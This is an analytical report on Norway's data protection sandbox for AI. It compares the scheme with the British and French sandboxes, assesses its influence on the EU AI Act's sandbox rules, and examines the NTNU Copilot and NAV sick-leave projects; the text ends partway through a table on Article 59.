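# The influence of Norway's data protection sandbox for AI on European regulators and the EU AI Act

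## How Norway's sandbox works, and how it compares with the British and French schemes

Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, has run a regulatory sandbox since 2020. It selects a few projects at a time, most of them involving artificial intelligence, works with them for some months on their data protection problems, and publishes its conclusions. The British and French data protection authorities, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), set up similar schemes. All three predate the EU's AI Act of 2024, which requires every member state to have an AI sandbox, and writers on the Act often call them its forerunners. Whether that description fits Norway's scheme depends partly on what kind of sandbox it is, because the term covers rather different things.

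### What a regulatory sandbox is

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator works with selected projects for a limited time and may relax the rules for them. The name comes from computing, where a sandbox is an isolated environment for running code without risk to other systems. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. Many of its participants were start-ups using blockchain or data analytics for services such as cross-border payments (Genicot, *From Blueprint to Reality*, 2024). Financial regulators in other countries followed, and then regulators in energy, health and transport.

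In finance and energy, a firm often needs a licence before it can offer a product, so the most useful thing a regulator can give it is a regulatory exemption, which lets it depart from a rule. The firm agrees a test plan with the regulator and keeps the exemption only as long as it follows the plan. German passenger transport law has a clause of this type, under which the licensing authority may exempt a new kind of transport service from the act, case by case, for up to four years, provided that this does not conflict with public transport interests.

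Data protection authorities have no power to waive the rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, so their sandboxes can only advise. The CNIL does not call its sandbox "regulatory", on the ground that personal data law does not let it lift legal constraints even temporarily. The ICO and Datatilsynet do use the word, though they grant no exemptions either. This difference in labels matters when someone cites the success of "regulatory sandboxes" in general, because a good result from a financial scheme with exemptions is weak evidence of how well an advice-only scheme works.

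Norway is outside the EU, but the GDPR applies there because the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. When an EU law concerns that market, the parties can add it to the agreement, and Norway then writes it into national law, as it did with the GDPR in 2018.

### How the Norwegian scheme began

Datatilsynet began lobbying for a sandbox a few years before 2020, partly inspired by a visit to England and exchanges with the ICO, according to *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025), which draws on interviews with three of the authority's officials. The government announced a data protection sandbox under Datatilsynet in its national AI strategy of January 2020. It hoped that the sandbox would help companies understand the rules better and get from testing to roll-out faster, and help the authorities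 spot risks early enough to write guidance about them.

The scheme opened in autumn 2020 and accepted its first projects in March 2021. Much of the working method came from the ICO, according to Agenda Kaupang's *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* (2023), an evaluation that Datatilsynet commissioned from a consultancy. The ministries that paid for the sandbox left its design almost entirely to Datatilsynet, because they knew little about sandboxes and did not want to steer a regulator that is supposed to be independent of them.

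The sandbox had a modest budget of 3 million Norwegian kroner in 2020, 9 million in 2021 and 9.2 million in 2022. Six ministries funded it jointly in 2021 and 2022. In autumn 2022 the government proposed permanent funding in the 2023 budget. It also widened the sandbox's scope from AI to privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation in general.

### From call to exit report

Each round starts with a public call. Under the original AI framework an applicant had to meet four conditions:

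- the project used AI or otherwise touched on it;
- it would benefit individuals or society;
- it stood to gain from taking part;
- Datatilsynet was the competent supervisory authority for it.

Datatilsynet also looks for unsettled legal questions that other organisations share. One official described the purpose to Paul and Åm as "helping many by helping one", and added that a question relevant to a single company calls for ordinary guidance. Applicants must also accept publicity, since Datatilsynet offers its guidance free "in exchange for full openness about the assessments that are made".

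An internal group interviews every applicant. An external reference group helps it judge each project's benefit to society. The reference group has members from Innovation Norway (the state's business development agency), the Norwegian Computing Center (a research institute), the Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud and Tekna (a union for graduates in science and technology). Datatilsynet's management makes the final choice.

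The participant and the authority then write an individual project plan. They usually choose which legal questions to take on at the first meeting, and may drop most of what the applicant asked about. Three to five workshops follow, normally over three to six months. At Datatilsynet, a project manager spends about half their working time on the project, usually with two colleagues, for example a lawyer and a technologist. The team may help with a data protection impact assessment, the written analysis of risks that the GDPR requires before certain uses of personal data, or suggest technical ways to collect less data. It does not supply a test platform or other technical infrastructure.

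Drafting of the exit report starts before the workshops end. Datatilsynet is mainly responsible for the text, consults the reference group during its approval process, and publishes the report.

Participants get no exemption and remain responsible for obeying the law throughout. Datatilsynet states in its framework that it does not intend to take corrective measures while an organisation is in the sandbox, but this is only a declaration of intent. Datatilsynet describes the conclusions as neither binding decisions nor prior approval, and participants may ignore the advice.

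Demand was high at first and then fell. The first round, in January 2021, drew 25 applicants for four places, and the second, in September 2021, drew 21 for the same number. The third drew 11 and the fourth, in February 2023, drew six. Datatilsynet attributed the decline to less advertising and, in the third round, to a narrower description of what it wanted. Agenda Kaupang adds that many early applicants mainly wanted to know whether they had a legal basis for using their data, and had probably misunderstood what the sandbox was for.

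By the end of 2024 Datatilsynet had carried out 16 projects. Private applicants outnumbered public ones by 41 to 22 over the first four rounds, yet Paul and Åm count nine projects aimed explicitly at public services or administration and four more that touched on them. The officials had not planned this public-sector focus and attributed it to the size of Norway's public bodies, which have the staff and experience that a small start-up lacks.

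### An example: Microsoft Copilot at a university

In December 2023 Datatilsynet chose four projects for its fifth round, all on generative AI. One came from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), which has about 9,000 employees and 43,000 students. NTNU wanted to know whether a large public body could lawfully use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built on a large language model and integrated into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Most of the legal difficulty arises because Copilot can access every document and email that its user can.

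*Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes the test from NTNU's side. The university had a catalogue of 376 administrative processes. The project team picked 15 that involved only open information and, together with Datatilsynet, narrowed these to three uses that many public bodies share: gathering material and drafting a first memo for a policy study, summarising meetings, and handling cases by email. Datatilsynet asked for real tasks and wanted NTNU to describe how each was done without the Microsoft 365 tools, with the tools staff already had, and with Copilot. It also wanted repeated runs by different users, to see whether the answers changed.

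Five IT administrators tried the system first and looked for files that were open to more people than they should have been. The number of users then rose to 10 and finally to 15. NTNU's data protection officer had assumed a maximum of five, had called for a new assessment if more joined, and had told the testers to clear out their accounts beforehand. The testers replied that it was unrealistic to go through tens of thousands of emails and chat messages. Support for Norwegian arrived only when the practical phase was nearly over, so the team had to change its test plan. The evidence is weaker than the design suggests, and Skipenes and colleagues present it as a snapshot from a small group, not as science.

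They published eight findings in June 2024. Copilot sometimes worked very well, and it was excellent for people who already knew how to do the task, since they could catch its mistakes. But it was early in its development, and the underlying Microsoft 365 platform was hard to manage. Copilot could affect how officials exercise public authority and how the organisation works. It processed personal data in new and uncontrolled ways, and an employer could use it to monitor staff. Paul and Åm give the example of a student who emails to ask for special exam arrangements on health grounds. The email gives Copilot access to sensitive health data without the student's agreement.

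Datatilsynet's exit report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), followed in November and covered a narrower set of legal questions. It left out cloud services in general, transfers of data outside Europe and Microsoft's own role under the GDPR. Datatilsynet's first demand was that an organisation put its own systems in order, because Copilot exposes and amplifies any weakness in access controls. The organisation should then choose specific tasks for Copilot, and check the legal basis and assess the risks for each one.

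Datatilsynet endorsed NTNU's findings but bluntly criticized the university's impact assessment. The assessment covered the technology as a whole rather than particular uses of data for particular purposes, so it did not meet the requirements of Article 35 of the GDPR. The authority also thought that Copilot's log of user interactions probably fell under a Norwegian ban on monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment, although an exception for running the network might apply. An inspector might turn findings like these into an order, but in the sandbox they were advice about a system that NTNU had not yet put into general use.

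Datatilsynet concluded that Norwegian organisations can use Microsoft 365 Copilot, but not all of them and not for everything. NTNU decided to start in small steps with selected roles rather than introduce it across the university. NTNU also announced on its *Copilot* page that Copilot Chat, a separate tool, would be unavailable to employees from 19 March 2026 until the university had completed new privacy and security assessments.

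### A joint sandbox with the financial regulator

The latest change in the Norwegian scheme is a joint sandbox with Finanstilsynet, the Financial Supervisory Authority, which already had a sandbox for financial technology. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* lists four reports from the joint sandbox, all dated 18 February 2026. They cover data sharing to stop payment fraud, data sharing between banks to combat money laundering, fraud prevention in the electronic identity BankID, and a channel for the public to report suspected insurance fraud. AI is no longer what the projects have in common, which is consistent with the scheme's wider scope since 2023.

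The participants are now larger and take part in groups. One project plan, Finanstilsynet's *Prosjektplan sandkasseprosjekt*, names the banks DNB, Nordea and SpareBank 1, the Eika alliance of savings banks and the Norwegian Computing Center. Participants have also begun to write final reports. Stø, the company behind BankID, wrote the one on its own project, and Datatilsynet credits the insurance report to Finans Norge Forsikringsdrift, the industry body that took part. These reports are based on the two authorities' guidance, but they represent the regulator's own view of the law less directly than the report on NTNU did.

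The projects also consider whether the rules themselves need changing. On the money laundering project with Eika and the consultancy KPMG, Datatilsynet's *Information sharing to strengthen anti-money laundering efforts* concludes that current law leaves "some, but limited" room for banks to share data.

### The British and French schemes

The three authorities work under almost the same data protection rules, and their schemes look broadly similar. The table is based on descriptions by Genicot, Agenda Kaupang, and Paul and Åm. The British column shows the scheme as it was in 2023.

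| | ICO (UK) | CNIL (France) | Datatilsynet (Norway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Before Norway's scheme, which borrowed its method | 2021 | Autumn 2020; first projects in March 2021 |
| Themes | Emerging technologies, biometrics, "exceptional innovations" | One per call: health (2021), education (2022), AI in public services (2023) | AI; since 2023, privacy-friendly innovation and digitalisation |
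| Selection | Open to organisations of various types and sizes that use personal data in innovative and safe ways | 2023 call: a committee of outsiders and CNIL members makes a shortlist, and the CNIL's president picks four | Interviews with all applicants, advice from an external reference group, final choice by management |
| Support and duration | Free access to the ICO's expertise | Six months of support, then a phase for carrying out the advice | Three to five workshops over three to six months |
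| Exemptions | None | None | None |
| Publication | Participants' experience can influence later ICO guidance | Summary of the work and recommendations on each project | Exit reports, plus webinars, podcasts and newsletters |
| Technical infrastructure | None | None | None |

The clearest difference in design is that the CNIL sets one theme per call. The 2023 call was for projects on AI in public services that were still under development. A private company could join only if it worked with a public body or met a need that several public bodies had identified. More than twenty organisations applied. The four winners were Albert, an assistant that helps civil servants find information and draft replies; a tool for advisers at the public employment service; a system that gives residents advice on saving water; and a project of the Paris transport operator RATP to detect events in video images.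 Norway's sandbox also came to emphasise the public sector, though Norway had not planned this.

The French procedure also has a separate phase after the advice, in which participants carry out the CNIL's recommendations. The CNIL publishes its summary only after that phase. A Norwegian project has no equivalent phase and ends with the exit report. Paul and Åm emphasise that Norway's sandbox, unlike others, makes willingness to be open a condition of entry. Officials abroad often ask their Norwegian colleagues why any business would apply on those terms without getting an exemption.

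## The case that Norway's sandbox was a model for others

Officials abroad probably would not have asked that question unless they had been watching Norway, and few similar schemes existed in the early years. Tech Brew's *To regulate AI, try playing in a sandbox* (2021) described the Norwegian scheme, then about two months old, as the world's first and so far only regulatory sandbox specific to AI. The ICO's sandbox was older, but it covered innovative uses of personal data in general.

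When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, Norway had already run an AI sandbox under the GDPR for three years and had published its conclusions. Paul and Åm point out that Norway's many public-sector projects overlap with the Act's high-risk categories, such as public services and law enforcement, on which the Act places most of its requirements. They call the scheme the most comprehensive regulatory environment for testing AI uses in Europe so far.

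Norway also had evidence that companies would join a sandbox that offered no exemption from the law, a point people disputed while the EU was negotiating the Act. LaCasse, in *Are EU AI Act sandboxes viable without GDPR waivers for experimentation?*, quotes two sceptics. Alberto Di Felice of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, wanted the Act to waive GDPR liability for experiments. Patrick Grady, a policy analyst, called the sandbox provisions "a sandbag" that would weigh firms down and give them little relief. Yet Datatilsynet's first round had offered only advice and drawn far more applicants than it had places. Erlend Andreas Gjære, who runs the security training company Secure Practice, admitted that a participant "could get shut down", but joined the first round because Datatilsynet had been approachable. The final Act gives participants no exemption from the law either, although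 it protects them from fines if they follow their sandbox plan in good faith.

The case that Norway's sandbox was a model for others is reasonable but circumstantial. A working example existed, lawmakers could have known about it, and the AI Act took a broadly similar approach. But an international body can list a sandbox without anyone learning from it, and officials can listen to the sandbox's staff and then design something else.

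### Citations by the European Parliament's researchers and the OECD

During the negotiations, the European Parliament's research service published *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes* (Madiega and Van De Pol, 2022). Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, an April 2026 note for the same service, cites that briefing for the fact that the UK and Norway had already set up sandboxes for AI products. But Marcelin also writes that the Commission first introduced "AI regulatory sandboxes" in its proposal of April 2021. The two statements are consistent only if the Act's sandbox is a separate category and the Norwegian scheme is part of its prehistory. For practical experience with the Act, Marcelin cites Spain, whose authority published guidelines in December 2025 based on its own sandbox.

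The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gave Norway more space. The OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has an annex of AI-related sandboxes with a paragraph on Datatilsynet's scheme. According to that paragraph, the scheme

- took its inspiration from the ICO's sandbox;
- guides companies towards products that comply with data protection law, are ethical and respect fundamental rights;
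- follows the principles of responsible AI proposed by the EU's high-level expert group;
- exempts companies from any enforcement measures during development, without an overall exemption from Norway's Personal Data Act.

The point about enforcement goes further than Datatilsynet's own framework, in which the regulator says only that it intends not to take corrective measures. The paragraph is also partly inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The OECD defines a regulatory sandbox as "a limited form of regulatory waiver or flexibility" and states that participating firms obtain a waiver from specific legal provisions or compliance processes, but Norway grants no such waivers. A looser passage allows for "additional guidance, or regulatory comfort", which would cover the Norwegian scheme. However, the OECD's lessons about investment and faster market entry come from financial sandboxes,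 mainly the British one, so Norway's inclusion in the annex doesn't mean that its results informed the paper's conclusions.

The list of contributors supports the same conclusion. The OECD thanks named officials from Germany, Japan, Mexico, Spain, the UK, Singapore and the European Commission for written contributions. It names no Norwegian, although it also thanks the national delegates and contact points as a group. Its example of a sandbox built around one law is the ICO's.

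A later OECD listing is weaker evidence still. Norway's own national contact point added the entry *Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025) to the OECD's online policy database in July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it that December. The entry lists the government's aims, such as getting AI solutions to market sooner, but it includes no results and doesn't mention any country that followed the example. The database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, so being listed is no particular distinction.

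### Conferences, advisers and a network of regulators

There is better evidence that people in Brussels listened to Datatilsynet. On 23 May 2022 its sandbox team organised a panel titled "A Sand Storm or Just a Breeze? What's the Fuss About Sandboxes?" at the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference (CPDP), a yearly specialist meeting in Brussels. ICO staff and members of the European Parliament took part, and Agenda Kaupang puts the audience at about 200. According to Paul and Åm, a Norwegian official told them that companies already had the GDPR and general guidance but wanted to know how the rules worked in practice. In the sandbox, the authority could examine in detail what fairness, transparency and data minimisation (collecting no more personal data than a task needs) mean for an actual AI system.

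The most direct claim of influence comes from Datatilsynet's annual report, *Årsrapport for 2022*, which says that Datatilsynet met political advisers in the EU who would take the Norwegian sandbox's experience into the AI Act process. If they did, Norwegian experience reached people working on the text, which is more than a citation. But this is Datatilsynet's own account of its achievements, and it doesn't name the advisers or their institutions, or identify a provision that they meant to change.

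The same report describes a European network of sandboxes that Datatilsynet coordinates. The network began with Datatilsynet, the ICO and the CNIL, and grew to include Iceland and Sweden during 2022. Datatilsynet's role is good evidence of its standing among regulators, since a body that merely followed the British would be an odd choice as coordinator. But the members could all learn from one another, and the ICO and the CNIL had sandboxes of their own.

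Datatilsynet could also influence other regulators through the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR. It attended most of the 100 to 150 meetings that the board and its expert groups held in 2022, and it believed its influence there had grown. But it was referring to questions of interpretation and large enforcement cases, and the annual report does not connect this influence to sandboxes.

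On 8 December 2022, Kari Laumann of Datatilsynet, the head of the Norwegian scheme, discussed sandboxes in a public broadcast with Gjære of Secure Practice and Yordanka Ivanova, a legal and policy officer in the Commission's AI policy unit (International Association of Privacy Professionals, *How to play in the AI sandbox*, 2022). The OECD also thanks Ivanova for a written contribution to its paper. LaCasse reports that Laumann was frank about how little the scheme offered, saying, "We basically give advice."

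Ivanova hoped that the more established data protection authorities would lead in developing best practice, as a step towards a uniform standard. This is close to saying that Norway should be a model. But the hope concerned how authorities would run their sandboxes once the law existed, and the Commission had written its proposal a year and a half earlier.

Interest also reached beyond Europe. On 10 October 2023, Datatilsynet's Laumann spoke at *Sandboxes for Data Governance*, a workshop of the UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF). Its organisers included staff of Brazil's data protection authority and of the Datasphere Initiative, which works on data governance.

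### Denmark, Luxembourg and Sweden

A copied design would be stronger evidence of Norway's influence than any number of panels, and later Nordic and European schemes are the obvious candidates. Denmark's data protection authority chose two projects from 23 applicants for its 2024 sandbox. Luxembourg's data protection authority set up a sandbox called Sandkëscht. In Sweden, the data protection authority, IMY, ran a pilot. eSam, through which Swedish public bodies cooperate on digitalisation, ran another, and its results appeared in February 2026.

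Some resemblance to Norway's sandbox was unavoidable, which weakens the case that it was a model for others. Since the GDPR rules out exemptions, any data protection authority's sandbox will consist mainly of dialogue and advice. Working closely with each project takes a lot of staff time, so the authority will admit few projects and have to choose among applicants. The Danish scheme, like Norway's first round, had far more applicants than places, but that may show only that demand was high and staff were scarce in both countries.

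The more distinctive features of Norway's sandbox would be a better test of whether other authorities copied it. These include compulsory publicity, an outside reference group and a preference for legal questions that many organisations share. If another authority had adopted these together and credited Datatilsynet in its founding documents, the case that it copied Norway would be strong.

Sweden had a documented working relationship with Datatilsynet, whose network it had joined by the end of 2022. Denmark's link is weaker. Agenda Kaupang's list of press coverage includes a May 2021 article about the Norwegian sandbox on the Danish technology site Version2, so Danish specialists could read about it well before their own authority opened one. For Luxembourg, the French scheme is at least as plausible a source, since it was next door and equally unable to grant exemptions. This evidence makes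 Norwegian influence likely in Sweden and possible in Denmark, but it does not establish that any of the three countries copied Norway.

There is better evidence that Norway's sandbox drew on the ICO's than that it influenced others. Datatilsynet's officials, an independent evaluation and the OECD all acknowledge the British influence. In March 2021, as its first projects were starting, Datatilsynet released a podcast episode on how the British succeed with innovation and privacy. Norway may still have been borrowing in 2023, when Agenda Kaupang recommended that Datatilsynet consider giving priority to particular areas, as the British sandbox does.

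There were also practical limits to what others could copy. Rashida Richardson, an AI researcher and legal scholar interviewed by Tech Brew, doubted that sandboxes scale, since even a well-resourced country had been able to take on only 16 per cent of applicants. Richardson thought the approach needs a regulator with money and power, which Europe has but the United States often lacks. Laumann also stressed the value of two and a half years of guaranteed government funding. Agenda Kaupang found that the Norwegian scheme needed more technical expertise, which matters if an authority wants to test AI systems as well as advise on the law.

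### Timing and common ancestry

The dates are the most serious problem for the view that Norway shaped the AI Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opens the first regulatory sandbox |
| 2019 | The European Parliament begins to call for regulatory sandboxes in its resolutions |
| January 2020 | Norway's government announces a data protection sandbox for AI |
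| March 2021 | Datatilsynet's first four projects begin |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, with provisions on sandboxes |
| January 2022 | Datatilsynet publishes its first exit report |
| May 2022 | Datatilsynet holds its panel in Brussels |
| 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act |

Sandboxes were a prominent part of the Commission's proposal. Tech Brew counted 38 uses of the word "sandbox", against 13 of "impact assessment" and four of "audit". When the proposal was published, the first participants in Norway's sandbox had been at work for only a few weeks. The first exit report, on a plan by the welfare administration NAV to predict how long people would stay on sick leave, came out nine months later. The Commission may well have known that Norway intended to open a sandbox, but it had no Norwegian results to learn from.

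The Commission also had plenty of other reasons to propose a sandbox. Its impact assessment, quoted by the OECD, noted that at least 12 member states supported regulatory sandboxes in their national AI strategies. Norway, which is not a member state, was not among them. At least 19 of the 408 position papers submitted to the public consultation discussed sandboxes, and the bodies that raised them included BusinessEurope, a federation of employers, and Technology Industries of Finland. Given this demand, it is hard to credit any single country with the idea, especially Norway, whose sandbox had barely opened.

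The Norwegian and EU sandboxes both descend from British financial regulation, which often explains their similarities more simply than Norwegian influence does. The ICO came first among data protection authorities. Cooper's *Can regulatory sandboxes help reduce AI privacy risks?* described it as two years into its project when Datatilsynet had just started.

Some of the influence also ran from the EU to Norway. The OECD states that the Norwegian scheme follows the principles of the EU's expert group. This fits Laumann's account at the December 2022 session, where Laumann said that EU strategies also call for innovation in line with European values and fundamental rights, and that this was the starting point for Norway's sandbox. The EU may therefore not have taken the phrase "responsible AI" from Norway, even though both use it.

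### Changes between the proposal and the final Act

The timing rules out the claim that Norway gave the Commission the idea. Norway could still have influenced later changes to the law, because three years passed between the proposal and the final text, and Datatilsynet was in contact with people in Brussels during that time. Any such influence should appear in the differences between the two texts.

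The biggest change is that sandboxes became compulsory. Ivanova confirmed in December 2022 that the draft did not require every member state's authority to create one, but the final Act requires each state to have at least one or to join another's. The timing is consistent with Norwegian influence, since Datatilsynet had met political advisers that same year. Yet in its annual report, signed in March 2023, Datatilsynet predicted only that the Act would *recommend* that all member states set up sandboxes. A more direct source may be Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the Act through the European Parliament. He told an IAPP podcast that he envisaged a sandbox in each member state to spur innovation across the continent. He may have heard about Norway's sandbox, but his reason for wanting sandboxes across Europe did not depend on it.

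Exit reports are a more plausible sign of Norwegian influence, but the Act's drafters could also have taken the idea from finance. The Commission's proposal did not mention exit reports, the final Act requires them, and they are the best-known product of the Norwegian scheme. Formal exits were already common in finance, however. The OECD cites 2018 work by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities that divides a sandbox into application, preparation, testing, and exit and evaluation.

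Norway makes publication a condition of entry to its sandbox, but the Act seems to have taken a different approach. A committee of the European Parliament called for more transparency about AI sandboxes in a draft report of April 2022. This was a month before Datatilsynet's panel in Brussels, though earlier contacts could have influenced the committee. The Norwegian officials whom Paul and Åm interviewed in 2024 were not impressed by the outcome. They saw openness as a key difference between their sandbox and the coming European ones, which seemed to them designed for more secretive dealings.

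In its consultation statements on European AI law, Datatilsynet also argued that an authority running a sandbox needs a clear definition of its role and a policy for balancing dialogue against enforcement. Paul and Åm, following earlier legal research, find the Act "remarkably vague" on what good sandbox design looks like from the regulator's side. The final text therefore shows little sign of Datatilsynet's advice on the question where it had the most experience to offer.

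The changes that did occur have other plausible sources, and the features most particular to Norway are the least reflected in the Act. This assessment would change if an amendment's written justification turned out to cite Norway, or if a negotiator testified that Norwegian experience had settled a point.

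## The case that the AI Act created a different kind of sandbox

The AI Act may reflect so little of Norway's practice because the Act's sandbox serves a different purpose. Datatilsynet advises organisations on how the GDPR applies to their plans for personal data. Under the AI Act, an authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system before it reaches the market, and issues documents that can later help the developer show that the system complies with the Act. The Act also protects participants from some fines and lets some of them reuse personal data, neither of which Datatilsynet can offer.

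### What Articles 57 and 58 require

The EU AI Act's *Article 57* requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. The competent authorities that each state designates to apply the Act must set up the sandbox, either alone or jointly with other countries. A state can also join an existing sandbox that gives it equivalent coverage.

The authority and the participant first agree on a sandbox plan with objectives, conditions, a timeframe and a method. The authority then gives guidance on the Act's requirements and helps identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can suspend testing if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk. If the system processes personal data, the data protection authority must take part and supervise that processing. At the end, the competent authority writes an exit report on the activities,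 results and lessons. On request, it also gives the participant written proof of what the participant did successfully.

Article 58 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to adopt common rules for all these sandboxes. Under those rules, authorities must decide on applications within three months, and taking part in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effect throughout the EU.

The AI Act's sandboxes are for "providers", meaning those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and market it or put it into service under their own name. Under Article 58, an organisation that just uses a system can apply only in partnership with a provider, and the system should not yet be on the market. These rules would have excluded one of Norway's best-known projects, in which NTNU wanted to use Copilot, which Microsoft had developed and already sold.

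### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended these articles. Secondary sources give different adoption dates, probably because the process had several steps. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and the two institutions signed it on 8 July, the date used in the Official Journal. The regulation appeared there on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

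The Omnibus postponed the deadline for national sandboxes by a year, to 2 August 2027. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as public services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For the first group, both deadlines were originally 2 August 2026, so sandboxes must now open at least four months before the requirements apply. That is still very little time. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day and takes three months to answer its first applicant, the applicant has one month left before the requirements apply.

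Under the final text, the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, "may establish" an EU-level sandbox, but it is not required to and no date is set. The law firm CMS described the original proposal as a sandbox that the Office would operate from 2028. The optional sandbox would cover the systems that the Office supervises itself, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model and those within very large online platforms or search engines.

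The Commission adopted the common rules on 10 November 2026, as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks the regulation, reproduces its preamble. Any provider or prospective provider within the scope of the AI Act can apply. Authorities should consider

- the regulatory or practical problem that the project faces;
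- how much regulators and the wider sector could learn from it;
- its benefit to society;
- how mature and how innovative it is.

Unsuccessful applicants can appeal, and participants must know and accept the terms before they enter. Small firms and public bodies pay nothing unless exceptional costs arise, but authorities may charge everyone else the actual cost. Small firms also get priority, whereas Norway's scheme came to depend on large public bodies. Authorities should use common templates, and the regulation specifies what an exit report must contain.

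The table compares the two kinds of sandbox.

| | Norway's sandbox | AI Act sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Data protection law | The AI Act and, where relevant, other laws |
| Fines | Datatilsynet intends not to take corrective measures | No fines under the AI Act for participants who follow the plan and guidance in good faith |
| Reuse of personal data | Participants need a legal basis in existing law | Article 59 permits it under ten conditions |
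| Testing on real people | Participants' own responsibility | Possible under the authority's supervision, with agreed safeguards |
| Effect of the exit report | Advice only | Authorities must take it "positively into account" |
| Publicity | A condition of entry | Exit report public only if both sides agree |

The two kinds of sandbox differ less in testing than they appear to. NTNU tried Copilot on real employees and real emails, and Datatilsynet helped design the test but did not authorise it. Under the AI Act, an authority has to agree the terms and safeguards of such a test in advance, and since the Omnibus the test plan has been part of the sandbox plan.

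### Fines and exemptions

Article 57 also rules out fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the system and gave guidance on compliance. Participants remain liable for damage to third parties, and authorities keep their other powers. Datatilsynet's non-binding promise is broader in one respect, because it covers corrective measures, which include orders and bans as well as fines.

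Genicot doubts that the protection will have much effect before a product is marketed. The structure of the Act supports this view, since most of its duties begin when a provider sells a system or puts it into service. The Act does not apply to earlier research, testing and development, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company that is still training a model therefore runs little risk of a fine under the AI Act, but it could easily break the GDPR, which applies as soon as the company uses personal data.

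The extension to other laws is therefore potentially the more valuable part, but Genicot doubts its reach too. The amended Article 2(7) supports this doubt, because it provides that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, without prejudice to Articles 4a and 59, and does not mention Article 57. A data protection authority could argue that it can still impose fines. The opposite reading is also possible, because otherwise the extension would not cover the GDPR, the most obvious of the other laws. A cautious company would probably want written confirmation from the data protection authority before relying on the protection from fines.

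Even where the protection works, an authority can still order the participant to comply, so it is not an exemption. The Norwegian officials whom Paul and Åm interviewed had doubts about exemptions. Early demand for their sandbox, which offered none, is fair evidence that exemptions are not essential. Because that demand later fell, it is weaker evidence that exemptions would be useless.

EU policy on sandboxes in general is more favourable to exemptions. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a recommendation that the Commission proposed on 9 September 2026 as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That December, member states agreed on common principles that allow sandboxes to include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, The Brussels Times, 2026).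 The recommendation is not binding and does not change the AI Act, but it suggests that the EU is not heading towards the advice-only model.

### Exit reports and publicity

An exit report under the AI Act has a formal effect, unlike a Norwegian one. A provider can use it, together with the written proof, in the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements. The bodies that check conformity must take these documents into account to speed up the procedure "to a reasonable extent". The effect is modest, because the checking body can still find that the system fails. According to the preamble on Europalov, leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval and creates no presumption that the system complies.

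This use of the report as evidence may partly explain why the Act is less open. A company that needs an exit report for its conformity assessment has good reason to want a candid account of its unreleased product and to keep that account from competitors. Under Article 57, the report becomes public only if the participant and the authority both explicitly agree. Even the Commission and the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, need the participant's agreement to see it. A university or a welfare agency can accept Norway's compulsory openness more easily than a start-up can.

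The Norwegian officials' suspicion that the European sandboxes would be secretive is therefore largely right about individual projects, but less fair to the system as a whole. Authorities must report every year on best practices, incidents and lessons learnt, and the Commission calls for wide dissemination of outcomes in its preamble. Still, a summary of lessons is a poor substitute for a report like the one on NTNU, which shows outsiders the facts, the legal reasoning and the regulator's criticism. If most participants refuse publication, the AI Act sandboxes will help far fewer organisations per project than Norway's does.

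### Would Article 59 have helped NAV?

The reuse of personal data is the clearest legal difference between the two kinds of sandbox, and one of Norway's first projects is a good test of it. NAV, the Norwegian welfare administration, must meet with a person on sick leave, their employer and usually their doctor by week 26 of the leave, unless the meeting is obviously unnecessary. It has to decide in week 17 whether to hold the meeting. NAV suspected it was holding too many of these meetings, so it built a machine learning tool to predict how long each person would remain on leave. An adviser would see the prediction, along with three factors pointing to a longer absence and three pointing to a shorter one, before deciding.

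Datatilsynet's exit report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), separated the legal basis for using the tool from the legal basis for developing it. NAV could have a legal basis for using it as decision support. But training it required data on many people who were no longer on sick leave, including diagnoses, sick-leave histories and free text from medical certificates. Datatilsynet found it "doubtful" that the welfare and administrative laws NAV relied on were clear enough for this. Without a legal basis for development, NAV could not lawfully use the finished tool either. Datatilsynet wanted the legislature to provide a clear basis.

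Suppose that NAV had brought the same project to an AI Act sandbox. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 59* page allows a participant to develop, train and test certain systems on personal data that someone lawfully collected for another purpose. All ten of these conditions must hold:

| Condition, in short | NAV's project |
|---|---|
| (a) The system serves a substantial public interest in a listed area | Probably met, since the list includes the efficiency and quality of public services |
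| (b) The data are necessary for meeting the requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough | Uncertain |
| (c) The participant can detect high risks to people's rights, reduce them and stop the processing if necessary | Achievable |
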